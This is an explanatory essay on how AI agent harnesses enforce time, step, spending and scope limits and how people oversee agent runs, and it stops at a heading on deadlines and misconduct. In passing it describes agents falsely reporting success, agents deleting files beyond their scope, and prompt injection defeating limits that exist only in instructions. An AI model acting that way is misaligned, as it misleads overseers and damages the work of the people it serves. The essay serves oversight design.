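# Bounded and Open-Ended Autonomy for AI Agents, and What Limits Do for Human Oversight

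## How an AI agent runs and how people oversee it

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly uses tools to act towards a goal someone has given it. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent told to "fix the failing tests" will run the tests, open the files that look responsible, edit them and run the tests again. It may take dozens of such actions before anyone reads about them. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, however many other agents stand in between. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much independence developers should design into agents, uses the looser term "user" for whoever issues a request, which can be another agent.

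A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot run a test or open a file by itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it instructions, carries out the actions it requests and can stop the whole process. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses for programming.

### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and Anthropic, in *Agent loop*, describe almost the same cycle for the two products:

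1. The harness assembles the context: the principal's request, any standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model reads the context and produces a reply. The reply may contain a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. The harness carries out the call, or refuses to.
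4. The harness adds the result to the context, whether that is a list of files, an error message or a refusal.
5. The cycle returns to step 2 and continues until a stopping condition holds.

A run is one stretch of this process, from start to stop. Anthropic's example takes four passes. On the first, the model has the tests run, and three fail. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and has the tests run again, and none fail. On the fourth, it writes a short report without calling a tool, which ends the run. If the user had capped the run at two passes, it would have ended after the model found the problem but before it fixed anything.

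The model can affect the outside world only through step 3. This makes it possible to limit an agent, because ordinary code can count the passes, check the clock or decline a call regardless of what the model has written. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists deciding when execution may stop as one of the harness's jobs. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) goes further and counts software as a harness only if it has at least one control that works even if the model disobeys. De Macedo considers instructions to the model the weakest control.

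Codex's harness has a sandbox that limits what a command can access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere need their own limits.

The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can process in one call, counted in tokens (roughly, word fragments). Every result adds to the context, so a long run eventually fills the window, and the harness then replaces the older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. An early instruction such as "leave the archive folder alone" could therefore disappear later in the run, unless the user has put it in a file that the harness sends again with every request.

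An agent can also start a subagent, which is another agent that handles part of the job. A subagent works in its own context window and, as Anthropic explains in *How Claude Code works*, returns only a summary. The first agent therefore has no information about the subagent's work beyond that summary.

### What ends a run

GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026), which announced spending caps for the company's Copilot agent, mentions three ways for a run to end: the agent finishes the task, a person stops it, or it reaches a limit. (Crashes end runs too, but nobody decides on those.)

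Codex and Claude Code both treat a run as finished when the model replies without calling a tool, but the task may still be incomplete. Bolin points out that the reply may be a question for the user. The reply may also be false. De Macedo starts from the case of an agent that hits an obstacle and reports a success that did not happen. An open-ended task can also keep a run going for a long time, because there is always something left to improve. Anthropic considers a run without limits fine for a well-defined task but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can lead to a long run.

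A person can interrupt an agent while it is running. In Claude Code, for example, pressing Escape cancels the current tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. This works well if someone is at the keyboard and has noticed a reason to step in. A limit takes effect even when nobody is watching, whether or not the work is complete. GitHub recommends its spending cap especially for automated jobs that nobody is monitoring.

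Suppose a software company asks an agent to clear unused files from its code repository, which stores the company's source code and the history of every change to it. The company sets a one-hour timeout, so the harness ends the run after an hour, whatever the agent is doing. A session of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent that gets stuck on GitHub's Actions servers also times out after an hour. The agent lists the files, searches the code for mentions of each one, deletes those that nothing mentions, runs the tests and repeats the process.

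The agent might report after twenty minutes that the job is done. An engineer might notice after thirty-five minutes that it is deleting scripts the accounts department runs by hand once a year, and press Escape to stop it. Or the agent might reach its one-hour limit, possibly after it has deleted a file but before it has repaired code that turned out to need that file.

This can happen even when the agent is competent and has no malicious intent. "Unused" is a vaguer word than it looks, and an hour is enough time to delete every file the company has. The timeout sets the latest time at which the agent stops, but it doesn't restrict which files the agent deletes. For this agent or any other, we therefore need to settle who decides when it stops and what it may do before then.

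### Four forms of oversight

Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the run and interrupt it, review the work when the run ends, or audit the records afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that how much oversight a "human in the loop" provides depends on where in the loop the human is, because someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a single command.

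**Approving each action** lets a person stop a harmful one before it happens, but people may check less carefully after many prompts. In the manual mode that Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so the engineer in the example would see every deletion beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That alone is little evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already answered fifty or more prompts.

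An automatic classifier, a second model that reviews actions in the person's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison probably favors the classifier, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had none of their own code at stake. Anthropic still acted on the result, and since 14 August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used the classifier by default. People do seem to pay attention when the question deserves it, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

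**Watching and interrupting** an agent requires fewer decisions but more vigilance than approving each step. Anthropic's usage data, reported by The Decoder in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, show that people shift toward this as they gain experience. New users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped checking each step and now intervene when something goes wrong.

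For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched a run as it happened. They usually noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking abnormally long. Some found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it and start over. The researchers suspect that developers seldom watched because the tasks were small and finished quickly. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and this explanation fits a ten-minute job better than one that runs overnight.

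**Reviewing at the end of a run** was the form of oversight those developers talked about most. An established way to do this for code is the pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone must accept before it enters the main copy. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* tells users to check the agent's work thoroughly before merging it, and where a project requires approvals, the person who assigned the task cannot approve the result. In the repository example, the engineer would see the complete list of deletions before any of them took effect. The drawback is the amount of reading involved. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had only a superficial understanding of code they had not written, and that they had to go through everything again after each correction by the agent. Many took shortcuts, for instance by treating the agent's plan as an accurate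 account of what it had done.

**Auditing** happens later, when the work may already be in use. Auditors have plenty of records to work from. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a file, and users can read the logs of Copilot's sessions during or after a run, as GitHub explains in *Using the Copilot coding agent logs*. An audit can establish which search led the agent to conclude that the accounts scripts were unused, and the company can then change the instructions for next time, but this cannot prevent the first loss. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) classes this sort of periodic checking as asynchronous oversight, as distinct from synchronous oversight, in which people monitor operations in real time and can intervene at once.

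The delay matters more when nobody can undo the action. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so a user can restore the old version, but Anthropic says there is no equivalent for actions on remote systems such as databases. If the agent in the example also had permission to delete from the company's live storage, the files would already be gone by the time someone reviewed its work at the end of the hour. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes it as "notification rather than control" when an agent consults a person only after an irreversible step.

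*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for human confirmation before high-impact actions, as well as monitoring and later review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so people have to make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is.

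Some oversight work happens before the run starts. The developers in the interviews set boundaries (one kept a list of things the agent must never delete) and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. Setting a timeout is also part of this preparation. When it expires, the agent stops at a review point, where a person can inspect its work before it does more.

### From Auto-GPT to goal modes

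The idea of running an agent unattended predates the current products. Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop. The user supplied a name, a role, an objective and up to five goals (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The project's description, quoted in a post titled *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, said the program developed and managed businesses "to increase net worth", an aim with no defined end point.

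By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to authorise its commands. The instructions on PyPI, a public index of Python software, describe authorising either one command at a time or a chosen number in a row. A continuous mode skipped authorisation. Auto-GPT's user guide advises against this mode, warning that it may cause the AI to "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The guide also lists an optional cap on the number of repetitions.

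Coding agents in 2026 offer unattended work as a standard feature, and the user specifies when the work is finished. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that this condition must be something a machine can measure, such as a page's loading time. In Claude Code's goal mode, the user writes a condition, such as that all tests in a folder pass. Each time the working model stops, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and judges whether the condition is met. If it is not, the agent continues. According to Anthropic's documentation, the second model cannot open files or run commands, so it can judge only from what the first model has put in the conversation.

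Codex also has a goal mode. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says the agent can work independently for many hours, stopping when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition. The document suggests treating this work as a background task that needs no monitoring. Claude Code's loop mode repeats an instruction at intervals. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a fixed-interval loop runs until the user cancels it or seven days pass.

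Anthropic's *Loop engineering* lists "the stop condition" as what the user hands over to the agent in goal mode. The company with the cluttered repository could write "remove all unused files, or stop after one hour" in this mode. No timer in the harness would enforce the one-hour limit, even though it would look the same as the earlier one. The working model reports its progress toward the limit, and the second model decides from the conversation whether the hour is up.

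## What makes autonomy bounded or open-ended

The company with the cluttered repository has now set the same one-hour limit twice, as a timeout in the harness and as a phrase in the agent's goal. The timeout is an enforced limit, meaning that software outside the model applies it. The phrase is a stated limit, meaning that the model has been told about it and whether it holds depends on how the model responds.

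An agent has bounded autonomy if it can choose its own actions, but only within limits that it does not set and cannot renew. For a single run, that requires three things:

- Rules outside the model guarantee that the run will end.
- Rules outside the model restrict what the agent can do in the meantime.
- Only someone other than the agent can renew the run or loosen those rules.

Autonomy is open-ended if the agent can keep acting with no fixed end, or if it can set or renew its own tasks and limits. A timer that stops an agent at midnight achieves little if the agent can change the timer's setting.

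*I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (Alglave, 2026) describes "bounded agentic systems" in similar terms. Designers fix in advance what such a system can see, which tools it has, what effects it can cause and when it stops, and no component can gain wider permissions when another component delegates work to it. Alglave contrasts these systems with adaptive ones, which may take on new roles and tools within governance rules. An adaptive system would still meet the three conditions if software enforced those rules and the rules guaranteed that the system would stop.

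Some definitions of "autonomous" cover only the open-ended kind. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt, quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, under which an autonomous system can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention. By that wording, an agent told to fix three failing tests is not autonomous, even if it works alone for hours. According to the entry, other definitions contradict the standard because they take the goal as given. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) traces the philosophical debate back to Kant, for whom autonomy meant that rational beings give themselves their own moral laws. Tallam gives Auto-GPT as an example of AI that defines its own objectives, although its users still typed in the overall objective.

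### Why stated limits are not enough

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, explains that a limit stated only in the instructions makes out-of-scope actions less likely but does not block them once the model requests them. The chance of a violation is therefore at least the chance that the model requests an out-of-scope action, which is at least the success rate of prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the model treats it as an instruction.

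Even a small chance of an out-of-scope request adds up over a long run. If each request independently has a one in a thousand chance of being out of scope, the chance of at least one in 500 requests is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With an enforced limit, the model might make just as many out-of-scope requests, but the harness would refuse them.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a collection of design patterns for agents, gives two simple examples of enforcement. One piece of code checks the remaining token budget before each call to the model and records the usage afterwards. Another checks each tool call against the permitted scope before it runs.

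Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what people can verify. An agent makes up its plans as it goes, so nobody can inspect all of them beforehand. It is more feasible to verify a small mechanism that blocks certain actions whatever the plan. But the mechanism can block only actions that pass through it, and it will enforce a rule even if the rule is badly written.

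Stated limits are still useful alongside enforced ones. For example, an agent told it has an hour can leave time to fix anything it breaks.

### Four questions about a run

Calling a run "bounded" can mean an answer to any of four questions:

1. How long can it last?
2. How much can the agent use, in steps, money or copies of itself?
3. Over what can it act: which files, accounts and people?
4. Who can extend any of this?

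The company's one-hour timeout limits only how long the agent runs. In that hour, the agent could delete files, start fifty subagents or, if it had the credentials, email the whole accounts department.

Limits on time and limits on amount overlap, because either can end a run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents caught in infinite loops, lists caps on turns, retries, budgets and recursion alongside timeouts. But an agent capped at twenty turns could run for two minutes, or for a day if every turn starts a slow set of tests.

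Money is only one of the amounts worth limiting. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that organisations should treat autonomy as a "budgeted privilege" instead of asking whether an agent can run for thirty minutes or several days. It proposes separate budgets for money, risk and human attention. A run that costs only two dollars can still produce code that takes a person a day to review. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a defence against attacks that make an agent waste resources. The defence estimates a normal budget from harmless runs, so it mostly concerns the amount of resources an agent uses.

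Foster distinguishes between an agent's capability to act on something and its authority to do so. An agent's login may allow it to delete a database, but that doesn't mean its principal has authorised the deletion for every goal. The principal can narrow this gap by giving the agent a login that cannot delete anything.

Teams can easily forget to decide who can extend a run. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) say that before a team delegates work to an agent, it must decide on the return of control, as well as what to delegate, with what authority and under what oversight. They find that teams currently bury these decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies.

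Foster wants agents to reason about their budgets, and to simplify the work or negotiate for more resources when they run low. This is compatible with bounded autonomy as long as someone else can refuse the extra resources. For a whole group of agents to be bounded, the power to extend their runs must lie outside the group, because two agents that can extend each other's runs could keep going indefinitely. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness in which authority and budget can only narrow from an agent to its subagents, so an agent that is running out of money cannot start a subagent with a fresh budget.

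### Capability, task length and bounded rationality

An agent can be capable without having much autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates the two separately. Reviewers first rate what a system can do on a five-level scale, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow. They then choose a permitted level based on factors such as the possible damage and whether anyone could reverse it. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company should not deploy the system in its current form. One level allows "open-ended" workflows within fixed constraints, but "open-ended" here means that the agent can choose how to do the task, and such a workflow may well have a deadline.

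The length of task a model can complete is also a measure of capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need, and the model usually needs much less. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

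Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by a user. Only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, which measure task difficulty rather than elapsed time.

An agent with a short time horizon can still run for a long time. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent that can manage only one-hour tasks could keep working for as long as someone kept adding problems.

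Bounded autonomy is different from "bounded rationality", an older idea from Herbert Simon. As Foster explains it, Simon argued that real decision-makers have limited information, computing power and time, so they look for a solution that is good enough instead of the best possible one. Every agent is bounded in this sense, including one that nobody can stop. Foster adds that an agent must continually decide how much money, computation and human attention to devote to a decision, so managing its own bounds becomes part of its work. An agent's autonomy would not be bounded if only the agent managed its bounds, which is one reason to have the harness enforce the important ones.

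### The five levels of user involvement

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, presents one of the more widely used scales. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. The essay illustrates all five levels with the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

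| Level | User's role | Who does what | The example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand | The user looks for reports, and the agent suggests searches and summarises what the user finds |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent reads reports while the user analyses data |
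| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can pause it or request changes | The agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it hits an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action | The agent asks for a password, then for approval of the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only read the logs or use an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

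The model, tools and computer are the same in every row, which is the essay's main argument for treating autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. Developers can make a strong agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on simple tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes approval checkpoints, which can be included in the harness to control how independently the agent acts.

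Usage data offer some support. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if capability alone were responsible. But the mix of users was also changing, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

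The essay's proposal for measuring autonomy partly blurs the distinction between how capable an agent is and how independently it is designed to work. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent passed a chosen success threshold. A weak agent built to work alone would fail without help and receive a lower autonomy level. An agent designed to wait for approval would also receive a lower level, so evaluators couldn't tell from the score alone whether the cause was weak ability or a design limit.

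*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to sort agents by risk, and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. There is no standard scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adapts a scale for self-driving cars in which the lower levels depend on whether a system can do a single automated task or a range of them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) would rule out agents at the top of any such scale.

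A scale of user roles leaves out how long the agent runs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* starts from a robotics definition of autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator "for a protracted period of ...", but drops that phrase from its own definition. An observer-level agent is at level 5 whether it has an enforced ten-minute timeout or no timeout. At the other end of the scale, a user could approve an agent's every action without setting an end to the run.

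The five levels also don't cover renewal, meaning who can give an agent more time. The essay discusses renewal only for its proposed certificates, which would state an agent's maximum level and which developers would have to renew after changing the agent's tools or environment.

The essay treats what an agent can act on separately, as "agency". In its example, an agent that runs continuously in the background with only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes agency a second scale with its own five levels. A developer can use the two scales to describe how involved the user is and how far the agent's tools reach, but not when the run ends.

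### Hard cases

Five hard-to-classify agents show why the four questions need separate answers. In the table, "open" means that the agent's description doesn't answer the question.

| Agent | How long? | How much? | Over what? | Who can extend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs for ever but can only read | Fails | Open | Passes for changes, open for secrets | Nothing to extend |
| Has ten minutes and full access to a production database | Passes | Open | Fails | Passes if the timeout is outside its control |
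| Has a one-hour limit and restarts automatically | Passes for each run, fails for the series | Open | Open | Fails |
| Has the instruction "maximise profit today" | Fails, because the limit is only stated | Fails | Fails | Open |
| Can ask for more time and always gets it | Passes on paper | Open | Open | Fails in practice |

**An agent that only reads** has open-ended autonomy by definition, but it may still be one of the safest agents a company runs. Anthropic had a model rate nearly a million tool calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Routine system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. The safety of a read-only agent depends largely on what it reads and whether it can send any of it elsewhere. As future work, *L3M* proposes an information budget that would keep a running total of the labelled data passing in or out of each agent. Such a budget would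 suit an agent that reads the payroll every night but never changes a file.

**The agent with the production database**, the live one that a business depends on, has the opposite problem. It will certainly stop, but it can delete a table with one command, so shortening its run to five minutes would hardly help. Its autonomy isn't bounded, because of what it can act on. It isn't open-ended either, provided that the agent cannot extend its own time, so some agents fit neither term.

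**Automatic restarts** defeat the purpose of the one-hour limit, even though each run still obeys it. A scheduler starts the agent again without the agent or anyone else deciding to renew the run, so the setup fails the test of who can extend it. The series of runs also has no end. Claude Code's fixed-interval loops avoid an endless series by expiring after seven days.

The instruction "Maximise profit today" states a time limit, but the agent's running time is bounded only if a timer enforces it. Even with a timer, the instruction doesn't cap what the agent may spend, restrict which accounts it may use, or set a level of profit at which the job is done. By contrast, "earn 500 dollars by selling old stock" gives the agent a point at which to stop. A loan the agent takes out at noon could also last for years after the run ends.

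**An agent that always gets more time** formally meets all three conditions, since someone else grants each extension and could refuse. But if that person never refuses, an agent with a one-hour limit and ten one-hour extensions has had an eleven-hour run. The agent's settings wouldn't show this, so an observer would have to check the record of requests to see whether anyone had ever refused one, and why. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and users might approve requests for another hour just as readily. Frequent approval isn't a failure in itself if the person looks at the work each time and it deserves another hour.

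An agent's boundedness therefore takes four answers to describe and can't be placed on a single scale. One agent is clearly more bounded than another only if its limits are at least as tight on every question and tighter on at least one. The permanent reader and the ten-minute database agent can't be ranked, because the reader has tighter limits on what it can do and the database agent has tighter limits on how long it runs. To make both safer, a company would give the reader an end date and the database agent a login with fewer permissions.

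## Limits on time, steps and spending

A company that gives an agent an end date still has to decide what to count, which software counts it, and what happens to the work when the agent reaches the limit.

A timeout can end a run in the middle of a command. A step limit, which caps tool calls or iterations of the agent's loop, takes effect only between steps, so the last step can still run for hours. A harness that checks the budget before each model call can still exceed it by the cost of one call, so it also needs to cap the length of each reply.

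Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Skills to Talent*, describe OneManCompany, a framework that organises agents like the staff of a company, with a human as chief executive. It has three "circuit breakers", all of which the user can adjust:

| What the system counts | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of review on a task | 3 | The task goes to a higher-level supervisor |
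| Running time of a task | 3,600 seconds | The system marks the task as failed |
| Total cost of the project | A sum the user sets | The project pauses |

According to Yu and colleagues, these limits guarantee that every round of work ends within a bounded time and cost, provided that the model, the tools and any outside services respect the timeout. That condition can easily fail. Suppose an agent asks an outside service to convert ten thousand files. After an hour, the harness can stop waiting and kill its own processes, but it can't shut down the service's computers. Unless the service accepts a request to cancel, the conversion continues and adds charges for a task the system has already marked as failed.

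The cost cap isn't exact either. In the paper's pseudocode, the system receives a task's cost only with its result, so it would count an expensive task toward the cap only after paying for it. Each agent runs one task at a time, but ten agents running expensive tasks at once could push the project well over its cap.

### What happens when a limit runs out

When a run reaches a limit, the harness can end it, pause it, hand it to a person or fall back to a safe default.

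Killing the run is the firmest of these, but it may not end the task. OneManCompany, for example, can retry a failed task a set number of times before it escalates. With two retries, a one-hour timeout allows up to three hours of work, and the later attempts start with whatever the first one left behind.

Pausing an agent keeps its context, so a person can review the work and let it continue. This suits a spending cap, because a paused agent makes no more calls to the model. But the agent's information can go out of date while it waits. An agent that resumes on Monday with a list of unused files from Friday may delete one that somebody started using over the weekend.

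A handover is a review point only if the task goes to a person, because otherwise no human has inspected the work. In OneManCompany, the higher-level supervisor will often be another agent, since the chief executive is the only human in the company.

A safe default is a harmless outcome that takes effect if nobody responds. For the agent that clears unused files, a good default is an unmerged pull request, because it leaves the main copy of the code unchanged. Some jobs have no harmless stopping point. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database to a new server could leave customers with neither the old database nor the new one, so the harness might do better to let the current step finish or to restore the old database.

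A limit can therefore do harm by leaving work half done. Databases avoid this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. A harness can do something similar with files it controls, but it can't take back an email. After a crash, OneManCompany puts interrupted tasks back in the queue and runs them again. If a task had already sent half its emails, some customers might get the same email twice.

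Another remedy is to set two limits. The agent gets an instruction to tidy up at fifty minutes, and the run ends at sixty. This gives the agent time to finish or undo its current change, but it also makes the agent aware of a deadline, which it may react to.

### One long run or eight short ones

Suppose an agent takes an out-of-scope action once every 50 hours on average, at a constant rate. In an 8-hour run, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − e^(−8/50), or about 15%. Splitting the work into eight 1-hour runs lowers the chance in each run to about 2%, but the chance over all eight is still about 15%.

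Shorter runs reduce how long an out-of-scope action goes unnoticed. Suppose a person reviews the work after every run and never misses anything. If an out-of-scope action is equally likely at any moment, it happens on average halfway through a run. The reviewer then finds it about 4 hours later if the run lasts 8 hours, and half an hour later if the run lasts one. With shorter runs, the agent has less time to build on its mistake, and the company can correct the instructions before the next run.

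The shorter timeout reduces the company's exposure to errors but not how often the agent makes them. Even if the company cancelled the remaining runs after the first discovery, the expected number of out-of-scope actions would fall only from 0.16 to 0.15. Early discovery also helps little when an action can't be undone, such as emailing the payroll to a journalist.

Reviewers miss some problems. If each review catches half of the problems present, including those that earlier reviews missed, the average delay rises to 1.5 hours of running time for the short runs and 12 hours for the long ones. The delay is still eight times as long for the long runs, but the short runs require someone to have time for eight reviews instead of one.

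### Whether the error rate stays constant

The calculation assumes that an agent is as likely to go out of scope in its eighth hour as in its first. The closest data are from METR, but they cover failure at the task rather than going out of scope, and they measure a task's length by how long it takes a human.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data on 170 mostly technical tasks fairly well. An agent's time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. A constant failure rate implies an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord claimed only that the pattern was roughly right for these tasks.

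Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped his earlier assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Its parameter k is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

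Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such a curve can't show what happens within a task, because it compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents will fail nearly all the long, hard tasks, so most successes on long tasks will come from easy ones. Success then falls more slowly with task length than a single constant failure rate would predict, which looks like a falling failure rate. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao simulated it and got a fitted k of 0.53 from data in which the true value was 1. In a model where tasks differ in difficulty like this, the fitted value is a lower limit on the true one. Hamilton's 0.6 is therefore compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises.

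Zhao also tested the same steps in a shorter and a longer task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a chain of simple sums, each using the result of the one before. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Errors also became more frequent later in the run, the opposite of what Hamilton's curve seemed to show.

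If that holds for real work, it is a reason to give agents smaller tasks. It is a weaker reason to use timeouts, because an agent stopped after 24 steps of a 48-step task has still been given the longer prompt. But doing sums is very different from clearing out a repository, and none of these works measures out-of-scope actions.

How the error rate changes over a run makes a large difference to the example. The table below keeps the chance of an error in the 8-hour run at 15% and assumes that the error rate resets at the start of each new run.

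| Error rate during a run | Chance in one 8-hour run | Chance over eight 1-hour runs | Average delay, 8-hour run | Average delay, 1-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 15% | 31% | 5 hours | 38 minutes |
| Constant (k = 1) | 15% | 15% | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Rises (k = 1.5) | 15% | 5.5% | 3.2 hours | 24 minutes |

In every row, short runs cut the time to discovery to an eighth. But if the rate of out-of-scope actions falls during a run, short runs also double the chance of one, because each restart returns the agent to its error-prone first minutes. Short runs are still worthwhile for actions that someone can undo, because the expected time such actions go undiscovered over the eight hours of work drops from 48 minutes to 14. For actions that nobody can undo, their number matters more than the delay, so frequent restarts could make things worse.

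### What limits cost

A limit can also stop an agent that would have succeeded. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of model and settings on made-up office tasks under fixed limits. Each reply could use up to 1,024 tokens and each run up to 128,000. The agent could make at most two more tool calls than the shortest correct solution needed, which is probably stricter than most real limits, since a company rarely knows the shortest solution in advance.

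Of 20,408 fully graded runs, 3,725 failed. Limits ended 91.5% of the failed runs, and 5.5% ended with a wrong conclusion. The 91.5% includes runs that the harness stopped early because the agent could no longer succeed within its remaining calls. Without those runs, the figure is 78.7%.

These figures don't prove that the limits caused the failures, because an agent that keeps repeating itself will also hit a limit eventually. Xu and colleagues tested one limit directly. They had noticed that some agents did much worse when the harness showed them 128 tools instead of 8, so they raised the cap on the length of a single reply sixteenfold. For the six combinations that most often hit the cap, the longer tool list lowered performance by 43.7 percentage points under the original cap and by 2.7 under the higher one. Most of these agents' trouble with the longer list therefore came from the cap.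 Many of the runs that hit it ended before the agent had called any tools, often because the model had used the whole reply on reasoning.

Looking only at successful runs wouldn't have revealed the problem. Their typical reply used 152 tokens, and 99% of their replies used 476 or fewer, so a cap of 1,024 seems generous. A company that sets its limits from successful runs could make the same mistake.

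A limit can also suddenly start causing failures as tasks get longer. Agents succeeded at 85% of tasks that needed 14 tool calls and at none that needed 30, where most runs exceeded the 128,000-token budget. A larger budget might have helped, but Xu and colleagues instead had an ordinary program make the routine calls, which left the model about one call in thirty. Success rose by 96.6 percentage points, and average use fell from about 130,000 tokens to 21,000. When an agent keeps running out of budget, parts of the job may not need an agent.

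Limits can also hide the reason for a failure. The benchmark's grader labelled 849 failures as problems with selecting tools, but the agent had made no tool calls in any of them, and nearly all had hit the reply cap. A harness should therefore record which limit ended a run. Otherwise, the company may spend a week improving its tool descriptions when it only needed to change the limit.

### Whether deadlines cause misconduct

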